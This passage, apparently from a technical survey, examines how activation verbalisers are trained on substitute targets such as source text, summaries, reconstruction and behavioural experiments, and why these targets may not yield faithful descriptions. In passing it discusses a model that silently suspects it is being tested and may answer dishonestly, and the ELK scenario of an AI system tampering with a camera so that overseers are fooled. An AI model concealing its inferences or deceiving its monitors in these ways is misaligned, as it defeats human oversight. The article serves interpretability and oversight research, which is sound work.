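# Training targets for natural-language explanations of neural network activations without labelled data

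## Activations, verbalisers and the missing labels

Activations are vectors of numbers that a language model produces as intermediate results of its computation. They can encode information the model never writes down, such as inferences about who the user is or whether the conversation is a test, but a person can't read this information from the raw numbers. An activation verbaliser is another language model that takes in an activation and describes in ordinary words what it encodes.

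Most supervised learning uses examples with known answers, as when a translation system learns from sentences that people have already translated. Verbalisers have no such examples, because nobody knows the correct descriptions of activations. They are therefore trained on substitute targets, and a verbaliser can do well on its target while describing things that the activation does not contain.

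### What an activation is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

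$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention step, which brings in information from other positions. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is a small network that processes each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the running vector after attention has added its output. An activation is the value of $h$ at one layer and one token position while the model processes a given text. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, consists of 4,096 numbers.

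An activation's content depends on its position and layer. The model that produced the activation, called the target model, reads from left to right. The activation can therefore depend only on the tokens up to and including its own position, which are called the source text. Each layer adds to the running vector, so a fact may be absent at an early layer and present at a later one.

Researchers still use several methods of reading activations that predate verbalisers. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a film review is positive. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's own output matrix to give the tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person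 or another model then labels each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. A verbaliser produces sentences instead of scores, token rankings or dictionary entries, and can in principle mention anything. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activation, but not whether the model uses it. The same caution applies to a verbaliser's explanations.

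### How a vector gets into a prompt

A language model normally takes text as input and first turns it into vectors, at which point a researcher can insert a vector from elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give their verbaliser a fixed prompt to describe the semantic content of an activation vector. The prompt contains one special token between a pair of tags. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the model then writes its description token by token, as it would any reply. The choice of constant matters a good deal. They recommend a value near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer, well above the length of a normal embedding, and suspect that the verbaliser's early layers change a large vector less.

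The alternative is to add the vector to whatever the placeholder already holds. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this just after the start of the network, at layer 1. Their prompt names the layer the activation came from, gives one question mark for each vector and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each question mark the stream $\mathbf{h}_i$ becomes

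$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the activation under study. The formula rescales the activation to the length of the vector it joins, so the same verbaliser can take inputs from different layers without separate calibration. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because outright replacement made the lengths of the activations grow excessively during training. A verbaliser of this kind, which answers questions about an activation, is an activation oracle.

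The verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the target model, so both use vectors of the same size. When the two models differ, the target's activations must be converted into a format the verbaliser can use. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a small adapter that turns activations from various models into inputs for one shared verbaliser.

In all these arrangements, the verbaliser gets information about the source text only through the vector. A sentence it writes may be based on the vector, the wording of the prompt, or patterns it learned in training about how texts usually go, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

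### From patching to training

The earliest of these methods, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), needed no training. It inserts an activation into a separate prompt designed to get an ordinary language model to state the activation's content. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". A model that continues the pattern of repetition should name whatever the vector at the question mark represents, so a vector taken from the word "CEO" should yield "CEO". With another prompt, the researchers decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, and the result changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. Across twelve tasks of extracting a fact or attribute, the method clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five of the other six.

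Ghandeharioun and colleagues cautioned that such a result shows what a model can produce from the vector, which may include information the vector doesn't hold. Cutting the vector off from its original prompt guarantees that nothing more from that prompt gets in, but the computation after the insertion can add information of its own.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed nearly the same idea in the same months. Their prompt amounts to "[X] Please repeat the previous message", with the activation in place of [X]. In most experiments they inserted five copies of the vector at layer 3 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a text-game task, the model recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the facts about an object's state, about as well as a linear probe with 100 labelled examples. They also found that the output can include content the activation doesn't hold. An activation that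 holds only Mount Everest might come out as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", because the model adds what it tends to write after that name. To address this, they scored each word of the output by how much its probability falls when the activation is absent and the preceding words stay the same.

Untrained patching puts a mid-network activation in the place of a word, which never happens during the model's training. Barez and colleagues note that the inserted vector can push the model into states unlike any it saw in training, so that part of the content is distorted or lost. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the untrained SelfIE method with a trained explainer on sparse-autoencoder directions in Llama-3.1-8B, for which reference descriptions exist. A judge model scored the explainer, which had been trained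 on such descriptions, at 76 out of 100 and SelfIE at 40, even though SelfIE got the best of five scalings for each vector. On whole activations, which the explainer had not seen in training, the gap was much narrower, about 50 against 43, on a different score that measures how well a description predicts where the vector is active. Training seems to help most on the kind of vector that the training data covers.

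Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, created training data without interpreting any vector. They put an instruction in front of a conversation, for example a request that the assistant "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and let the target model process it. Since they know the instruction, they know that the answer to a question like "In what way does the assistant craft its responses to the user?" is with a sense of self-assured victory. Another language model wrote the instructions and 16,732 question-answer pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned a verbaliser to give the answer when it receives the question and the activations. In part of the data they withheld the activations of the instruction itself, so that the verbaliser had to pick up the instruction's effect on later tokens instead of reading the instruction back.

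In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues extended this recipe with seven classification datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions, and a task of predicting the text around an activation, for about a million examples in all.

### Why true labels are missing

Pan and colleagues compare their method to training models that answer questions about pictures. However, annotators cannot check whether "self-assured victory" fits a vector of 4,096 numbers the way they can check a caption against a photograph. The *LatentQA* abstract for ICLR 2026 accurately calls the data "pseudo-labeled", because each label is a fact about the prompt. The label is true of the vector only if the instruction left a trace at that layer and token, which the way the data is constructed does not ensure.

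Asking the target model does not provide a reliable label either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss a model that suspects, without saying so, that researchers are testing it. If asked later, the model can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and its answer may not be honest. They treat the model's underlying beliefs as unobservable, but they can build situations in which the suspicion should be stronger or weaker and check whether the descriptions change in the right direction. This check tests little else about the descriptions.

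Researchers can produce labels by construction when they control everything about the setting. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes two artificial settings, a story and a marketplace, each made by filling the slots of a fixed template, so that a program can compute what every activation should contain. The program must still account for token position, since at a given point the model may not yet have read a slot, or the slot's trace may have faded. Such templates are better suited to testing than to training, because a verbaliser trained only on stories with six slots would be of little use on a legal contract or a page of code. The same objection applies, less severely, to LatentQA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that supervised methods can train only on cases where the truth is available, so the training data is narrow and the verbaliser has to generalise to everything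 else. The training data mostly excludes the cases of most interest for safety, where a model has worked something out and not said it.

### Four substitutes and twelve apples

For wider coverage researchers turn to targets that they can produce for any text, or at least for any experiment they can run:

- **Source text.** The verbaliser learns to reproduce the words before the activation or to predict the words after it, as in the context task of Karvonen and colleagues.
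- **Summary.** Another language model reads the source text and writes a short account of it, and the verbaliser learns to produce that account from the activation alone.
- **Reconstruction.** A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's description, and the verbaliser earns more reward the closer the result; the pair is a natural language autoencoder.
- **Behaviour.** Researchers run an experiment on the target model, such as swapping one activation for another, and the verbaliser learns to state the measured result, as in the work of Li and colleagues.

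The source text and the summary are text-derived targets, which researchers can make without looking inside the target model. Researchers ultimately want a faithful description, which states what the activation encodes and nothing else.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. The target model is given the text "Maria has 12 apples. She gives 5 to Tom and now has", and researchers take the activation at the final "has" from a middle layer. The number 7 does not appear in the text. The model will need it to continue the text well, but the activation at that layer may encode the result of the subtraction, only the 12 and the 5, or little more than a prediction that some number comes next.

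| Target | What the verbaliser learns to write | When "7" appears in it |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | "She gives 5 to Tom and now" (the words before), or "7 apples left" (the words after) | Only in the words after, if the author of the text wrote it there |
| Summary | "A word problem about giving away apples; a number should follow" | If the summarising model does the subtraction |
| Reconstruction | Any wording from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector | If naming 7 brings the rebuilt vector closer |
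| Behaviour | "The output changes from 7 to 8", after a swap with the activation from a text in which Maria gives away 4 | If the target model outputs 7 in the experiment |

If the target model has not done the subtraction at this layer, a verbaliser trained to predict the continuation can still be rewarded for "7" by finding 12 and 5 in the vector and subtracting them itself. Researchers at Anthropic describe the same risk for activation oracles: a model's activations may represent several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to guess demographics may infer it. If the vector does contain the 7, a verbaliser trained to repeat the preceding words gets no reward for mentioning it, and is penalised for writing "7" where the text had "5". The behavioural target is the only one of the four whose wording comes from a measurement on the target model.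 If the swap changes nothing, the correct answer is that the output stays at 7. If the output changes, the activation carried information that affected it, but the experiment does not show whether that information was the final result or part of the calculation.

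## What must hold for the text to stand in for a description of the activation

Researchers who use text-derived targets assume that a verbaliser learns to describe a vector by learning to produce passages or summaries from it. Judging that assumption requires distinguishing four things, any two of which can differ: what the source text says, what someone could decode from the activation, what the target model uses later, and what the verbaliser writes. The table reuses the example of Maria, who has 12 apples and gives 5 to Tom.

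| Pair | A case where the two differ |
|---|---|
| Text / decodable content | A probe reads 7 from the activation, and the text never mentions 7 |
| Text / later use | The text names Tom, but the model would continue in the same way for any other name |
| Text / verbaliser's output | The verbaliser writes "Anna gives away some pears" |
| Decodable content / later use | A probe recovers Tom's name, but removing the name from the vector leaves the model's answer at 7 |
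| Decodable content / verbaliser's output | A probe reads 7, and the verbaliser writes only "a word problem about apples" |
| Later use / verbaliser's output | The verbaliser writes "7", but the vector holds only 12 and 5, which a later layer subtracts |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the start of a rhyming couplet. The description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, although the line itself doesn't. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So the rabbit could be decoded from the activation even though the text didn't mention it, and the model was at least partly using it. The failures are hard to interpret because the plan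 may have more influence at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost when the vectors are rebuilt.

### Five premises

The case for text-derived targets rests on five premises:

1. The activation is a function of the source text and the model's weights.
2. The activation retains the text's content.
3. What it retains is what the model represents, in some useful sense of "represents".
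4. A summariser selects the same content from the text as the target model does.
5. A verbaliser that has learned to report the text's content will also report content that the text doesn't state.

The first premise holds because a transformer with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But if researchers run one passage through a model before and after fine-tuning, or take activations at layers 5 and 30, the vectors differ while the text-derived target stays the same. Training on such targets therefore doesn't teach the verbaliser to mention what makes the vectors different.

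*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines privileged information as information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In the paper's example, a verbaliser names the country a person called Alice comes from. The answer is privileged only if the target model added the country to the activation, not if the verbaliser supplied it. The paper also separates tests of whether a model has removed information about its input from tests of whether it has added any. A target made from the text can help only with tests of removal. If the verbaliser keeps failing on some kind of content, the activation probably no longer contains that content or encodes it in a form that is hard to read.

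### What the information theory permits

The entropy $H(h)$ is the number of bits needed on average to identify which activation occurred, and $H(h\mid x)$ is the number still needed by someone who knows the text $x$. The mutual information $I(h;x) = H(h) - H(h\mid x)$ is the saving. With the weights, layer and position fixed, $h = f(x)$, so the text settles everything about the activation and

$$H(h\mid x) = 0.$$

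The verbaliser writes its description $z$ from $h$ alone, perhaps with some random sampling that has nothing to do with the text. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Therefore

$$I(z;x) \le I(h;x).$$

A description can't carry more information about the text than the activation does. Some of the verbaliser's guesses will be right, but on average guessing can't exceed this limit.

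The two facts together give something stronger. The chain rule splits the information that $z$ carries about the text and the activation jointly in two ways:

$$I(z;h) + I(z;x\mid h) \;=\; I(z;x) + I(z;h\mid x).$$

The second term on the left is zero because the verbaliser's only input is $h$, and the second term on the right is zero because $x$ determines $h$. This leaves $I(z;x) = I(z;h)$, so a description carries as much information about the activation as it does about the text. A verbaliser that becomes more informative about the text must therefore also become more informative about the activation, which seems to be the result that text-derived targets need.

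Mutual information measures only how well $z$ distinguishes one activation from another, which a serial number does as well as a description. Anyone who has the source text and the target model can compute the activation, so a verbatim copy of the text already reaches the maximum. Adding "the model has worked out that 7 apples remain" to the copy adds zero bits, because 7 follows from the text. Training on the source text rewards copying directly. The loss is the average of $-\log q(x\mid h)$, where $q$ is the probability the verbaliser gives to the true text. Its minimum is $H(x\mid h)$, which a verbaliser reaches by recovering the words as well as the activation allows.

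A small invented case makes this concrete. Each text consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and each number is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. There are 16 possible texts, so identifying one takes 4 bits. Model A adds the numbers, and its activation is $(a, b, a+b)$. Model B doesn't add them, and its activation is $(a, b)$. For the text "2, 3", a verbaliser might write any of these:

| Description | Bits about the text | For model A | For model B |
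|---|---|---|---|
| "The numbers are 2 and 3" | 4 | True but leaves out the sum | Faithful and complete |
| "The sum is 5" | 2.66 | True but incomplete | Reports a sum the model never computed |
| "The numbers are 2 and 3 and the sum is 5" | 4 | Faithful and complete | Adds a sum the model never computed |
| "11", a code for $4a+b$ | 4 | Unreadable without the code | Unreadable without the code |

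The sum carries 2.66 bits because its seven possible values are not equally likely. The column of bits is the same for both models, so no training signal based on it can teach a verbaliser to mention the sum for A and leave it out for B. A length limit doesn't help, because if the description has room for one plain number, the sum carries more bits than $a$, which carries only 2, for both models, even though the verbaliser has to do the addition itself for B.

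### Different texts, different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about how much of the text an activation retains: standard transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts always produce different activations at the last token.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives them different activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same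 final activation. They also show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps can't move the weights to a setting where the activations are the same. Exceptions have to be engineered, for instance by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding.

They then looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, counting any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. They found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. In a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

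The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. At 16 bits per number, the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B activation take up 65,536 bits, while specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible token sequences than possible activations, so some sequences must share an activation. Real documents are much more predictable than random tokens, so the limit for them is far higher.

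Even if different prompts always produce different activations, it may still be hard to recover a prompt from its activation. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts exactly with an algorithm that tries vocabulary items one position at a time until the resulting activation matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it got every token right in GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. But the algorithm needs the activation at every position, and a verbaliser often has only the last one. Nikolaou and colleagues write that recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

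Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Llama model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer questions from the reconstruction alone. When the text was reconstructed from the activations at all positions, the ordinary model named a country's currency correctly in 82 per cent of cases and a star's constellation in 42 per cent, about as well as with the original text. With a single activation, the figures were 23 and 5 per cent. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if one can actually find an inversion function.

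Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information does not explain why a probe fails. If they are right, it is trivial to say that the information is in the activation, because an activation that identifies its text also determines everything that follows from the text, such as the number of apples left, the number of times the letter e occurs, or whether the number of letters is prime. The activation would contain these facts even if the model had computed none of them, just as an encrypted copy of the text would.

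### Usable information

Claims about what a model represents therefore need a notion of information that takes account of how hard it is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use, and ask how much better the best of them predicts $Y$ when it sees $X$ than when it sees nothing:

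$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true answer given $X$, and the infimum corresponds to the best predictor in the family. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, the result is the share of variance that the best regression explains, up to a scale factor.

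An encrypted message illustrates usable information. The ciphertext carries as much information as the plain text in the ordinary sense, but almost none that is usable by an observer who can read but can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, which violates the data processing inequality, because that inequality holds only for observers with unlimited computing power. A neural network's layers do something similar when they make facts about the input easier to read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between networks, using ordinary mutual information for what a representation encodes and usable information for how it encodes it.

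Under this definition, the two adding models finally differ when an observer can read only one entry of the activation. For model A, the observer gets all 2.66 bits about the sum from the third entry. For model B, the best it can do is read $a$ or $b$, which leaves four equally likely sums and yields 0.66 bits. If the observer can add two entries together, it gets 2.66 bits from either model.

A verbaliser is a language model and can do arithmetic, so the more capable it is, the more of what it could work out for itself counts as present in the activation. The later layers of the target model would be a better choice of observer, because a fact in a form they can't use has no effect on the output. But they may not use a fact even when they could. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting models to disclose their knowledge, gives some informal signs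 of knowledge that require more than usability, though it doesn't offer them as a definition. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking causes the model to predict better. For Maria's apples, something in the vector would have to follow the remainder across many such problems, and the model would have to do worse without it. A verbaliser can learn to reproduce the source text perfectly without anyone having checked either condition, so a low training loss doesn't support the premise that the retained content is what the model represents.

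### Whose selection a summary reflects

A summary at least omits some of the text, as a faithful description of the activation must. But the summariser selects what to keep based only on the text, without access to the activation. Its selection matches the target model's only to the extent that the two models happen to prioritise the same information.

A summary of the text may overlap with what the activation encodes, because the summariser and the target model have both learned from large amounts of similar text, and the topic, genre and speaker matter for both summarising a passage and continuing it. But an activation in the middle of a text mostly helps predict the next few tokens. Partway through a contract clause, the target model may need to keep track of the clause number, an open bracket and whether the subject of the sentence is plural, while a summariser would more likely name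 the parties and say what the contract is about. A strong summariser may also catch an allusion that a small target model missed, and the verbaliser then learns to attribute the allusion to the target model.

Successful training doesn't show that a summary of the text can stand in for a description of the activation. If the mapping from texts to activations is injective, the activation determines any summary that a fixed procedure would make of the text, whether or not the target model uses anything in that summary. A verbaliser that produces accurate summaries therefore shows only that the gist of the text can be recovered from the activation. Later training doesn't necessarily correct a bad start either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder that began with implausible statements came close to the usual reconstruction accuracy while 99.3 per cent of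 its statements were implausible.

### The translator and the simulator

The fifth premise matters most for researchers' intended uses, because they can find out what a text says without a verbaliser. Christiano and colleagues analysed the same difficulty before trained verbalisers existed. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly in these cases, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, even though the footage doesn't show it.

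One could attach a "reporter" to the predictor's internal computation and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The training cases have to be simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator works out which of the predictor's internal variables correspond to human concepts and uses those to answer. The human simulator takes the predicted footage and answers with whatever a person watching it would believe. If the labels are all correct, both reporters give the same answers on every training case and so have the same loss. They disagree in the cases that matter, where the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

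For a verbaliser, the source text corresponds to the footage in the thought experiment. A translator would put what the vector encodes into words. A simulator would recover the text, or enough of it, and write what a reader of that text would write. In some ways text-derived targets are worse than the labels in the thought experiment. Suppose the target model gets the subtraction wrong and its activation encodes 8. A summary that does the arithmetic will give 7, and training will then penalise the translator for reporting the 8 that the activation encodes. The same happens whenever the target model misses something that the summariser notices. Christiano and colleagues similarly point out that if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistake.

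They also looked for ways to make the simulator more expensive than the translator, and found a counterexample to each:

- **Complexity.** A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, so one could penalise complicated reporters. But if the predictor is large enough, the mapping from its variables to human concepts becomes more complicated still.
- **Computation.** A translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, so one could penalise slow reporters. This fails if the reasoning that people need for the training cases is cheap to imitate. Christiano and colleagues consider this the more hopeful route, because a cleverly chosen data set might make imitation costly.
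- **Dependence on late results.** The predictor computes the footage last, so one could penalise reporters that rely on the end of its computation. But if a thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal, it's clear early on that nobody will notice a theft, and only later whether there is one.

The complexity penalty seems even weaker for verbalisers. They are already good at reading texts and commenting on them when training starts, so they don't have to learn the most complex part of the simulator.

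The best reply is that a verbaliser doesn't see the text. To simulate a reader, it must first recover the text from a vector, and with one vector this often works badly, as the reconstruction results from Llama suggest. Suppose that in a long conversation the target model has concluded from a dozen scattered remarks that the user is a teenager. The conclusion may be easy to read from the activation, while the remarks may be nearly impossible to recover. A verbaliser rewarded for saying "teenager" would then do better to translate the activation directly than to reconstruct the remarks and infer the user's age from them. Discussing their work, Karvonen and colleagues make the related argument that recovering a text is trivial for a model that can see it but difficult, and therefore useful as training, for a model that has only activations.

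This reply helps only if the target contains the conclusion. The source text contains it if somebody wrote it down, and a summary contains it if the summariser drew the same inference. The simulator can often produce a plausible summary from a rough idea of the text, without the exact words.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Several restricted what the reporter could see, and the center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples. Hiding a random part of the predictor's activations fails if a simulator needs fewer of them than a translator does, because any subset that is enough for the translator is then almost certainly enough for the simulator. Compressing the activations until nobody can reconstruct the footage is harder to defeat. The compressor could itself simulate a person and pass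 on only that person's beliefs, but the center isn't sure this is computationally feasible, and it expects the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and simulate in others. A single activation late in a long text is roughly this sort of compression, although the target model's training shaped it to predict the next words, not to hide the earlier ones.

These counterexamples describe the worst case, and the Alignment Research Center was looking for methods that can't fail. Experiments on today's verbalisers have so far found evidence of both translation and simulation. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles can report facts that researchers had fine-tuned into a target model and that aren't in the input text, even though the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested verbalisers that contained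 information the target model lacked, and found that the verbalisers made up answers from their own knowledge.

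## The source text as the target

The simplest text-derived target is the text itself. Any document can supply examples, so only the available computing power limits their number.

### The loss and its optimum

Given an activation $h$ and a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the verbaliser $q$ assigns a probability to each token in turn. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log q(x\mid h) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid h,\,x_{<t}),$$

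which is the token-level cross-entropy. The symbol $x_{<t}$ stands for the true words before token $t$, because during training the verbaliser continues from the real text and not from its own guesses. Many implementations divide the sum by $T$, which makes no difference to the optimum if all the texts are equally long.

To find the best possible verbaliser, let $p(x\mid h)$ be the true distribution of texts that go with an activation. The average loss then splits into two parts:

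$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(x\mid h)\big] = H(x\mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\sum_x p(x\mid h)\log\frac{p(x\mid h)}{q(x\mid h)}\right].$$

The first part does not depend on the verbaliser. The sum in the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. The optimum is therefore $q(x\mid h) = p(x\mid h)$.

If different texts always produce different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for standard transformers, the optimum $p(x\mid h)$ puts all its probability on one text. In practice, a trained verbaliser recovers far less information from the activation. Suppose it can use only some features of the activation, $g(h)$, such as the topic, the genre and a few of the words. Replacing $h$ with $g(h)$ in the derivation then gives the optimum $p(x\mid g(h))$, a mixture of all the texts that share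 those features. When these texts differ in a detail, the verbaliser fills it in according to how often each version occurs.

Suppose that a verbaliser can read some features of the source text from the activation about Maria. Among the texts that fit those features, she has "12" apples in 40 per cent, "10" in 30 per cent, "15" in 20 per cent and "some" in 10 per cent. Cross-entropy is lowest when the verbaliser gives the four words these same probabilities. If it then samples its output, the word will differ from the source text 70 per cent of the time. If it always writes the most likely word, the word will differ 60 per cent of the time. A more cautious verbaliser might give "some" a probability of 70 per cent and each number 10 per cent. It would make fewer false claims, but its average loss on this word would be 3.04 bits instead of 1.85. Cross-entropy therefore trains a verbaliser to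 guess specific details as often as they occur in the matching texts, and penalises it for being vaguer than those texts.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) contains a real example of this pattern. The decoded activation came from a Wikipedia list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film, which introduces 18 films. The output had the right subject and almost the right layout, but it named the 80th awards and 14 films. Wikipedia has similar lists for many years, and nothing in the output's wording shows that the year was a guess.

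The verbaliser's probabilities do reflect its uncertainty, and repeated sampling can reveal it. InversionView, an earlier method that Zhao and colleagues discuss, samples many inputs that fit an activation and uses them as the explanation. If the samples agree on an award ceremony but disagree on the year, the reader should trust only the ceremony. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with an oracle that had to name a secret word. Its answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time overall. In the 19.4 per cent of cases where at least eight out of ten samples agreed, the answer was right 94.3 per cent of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence when the training texts heavily favour one answer, because the samples will then agree whatever the activation contains.

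### Words before, words after and whole texts

The words before an activation and the words after it make quite different targets. Bauer and colleagues call predicting the earlier words "past lens" (or "PastLens") and predicting the later words "future lens".

When the verbaliser is trained to predict the preceding words, the target model has already read everything the verbaliser must write. The verbaliser learns how the vector stores vocabulary, names, topic and style. It gets no reward for reporting an inference unless the inference also helps it guess the words. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, the verbaliser never has to predict the tokens that supplied the activations, so it can't succeed by naming the word at the activation's own position.

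The words that follow seem a better match for an activation's purpose, since the target model's training shaped the activation to help predict them. For example, a verbaliser that detected a planned rhyme would earn a reward if the rhyme then appeared. But in ordinary web text, the next words come from a human author who knew nothing of the model's plans. Bauer and colleagues point out that predicting such text requires knowledge of what came before, but little knowledge of what the model is thinking.

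They therefore prefer on-policy text, which is text that the target model has written. Its continuation depends on the model's own computation. The last-layer activation fixes the model's probabilities for the next token, so the optimal prediction of that token is the model's own distribution. Later tokens depend less directly on the activation, because they also depend on which tokens the model happens to sample along the way.

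*Rep2Text* takes the third option and makes an entire short text the target. The verbaliser gets only the last token's activation and must write the text from the beginning. A small adapter turns the activation into several vectors, which are placed at the start of the prompt, and a decoder language model writes the text. Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages, which were 16 tokens long in most experiments, and left the decoder unchanged. Training the decoder as well improved word overlap by only 0.03, so the adapter seems to be mainly responsible for making the activation readable.

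On 1,000 unseen 16-token passages, single-word overlap between output and source ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1, depending on the models. A judge model scored topic preservation much higher, between 0.86 and 0.92. The gap widened with passage length. For Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to about 0.36 at 64, while the topic was preserved much better. For a smaller Llama model, overlap fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and was the same at 256. Words such as "the" and "of" would keep overlap above zero even if no specific content were recovered, so 0.30 may mean very little recovery.

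Some of this success could come from the decoder's knowledge of what Wikipedia articles are usually like. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training on random pairs of activations and passages, and the verbaliser's scores dropped sharply. In random pairs, the activation contains no information about the passage, so the optimum is $p(x)$, the general distribution of passages, and the verbaliser can only write typical Wikipedia text.

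They also smoothed the targets slightly. Instead of asking for probability 1 on the true token, the loss asks for a little over 0.925 and spreads the rest evenly over the whole vocabulary. The optimum for each token becomes

$$q(v\mid h,x_{<t}) = (1-\epsilon)\,p(v\mid h,x_{<t}) + \frac{\epsilon}{|V|}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.075,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Smoothing makes the verbaliser less confident but leaves the ranking of tokens as it was, so at the optimum the likeliest word is still the same guess.

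A whole-text target is useful for measuring how much wording one vector retains, but less useful for finding out what the model does with that wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, the topic scores were stable from layer 10 to layer 20, with a separate adapter for each layer, so they don't show what the model computed between those layers.

### The activation oracle mixture

The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues get most of their training from context prediction, which covers the words on both sides. The appendix to their paper gives the full mixture:

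| Training data | Examples | Activations supplied | What the oracle must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | One in half the examples, otherwise 1 to 50 in a row | The previous or the next 1 to 50 tokens |
| Classification, 48,000 examples from each of seven datasets | 336,000 | One in two thirds of the examples, otherwise 1 to 50 in a row | The answer to a yes-or-no question |
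| Questions about system prompts, from LatentQA | 64,000 | All those of a chosen segment in half the examples, otherwise 1 to 3 in a row | An answer in ordinary language |

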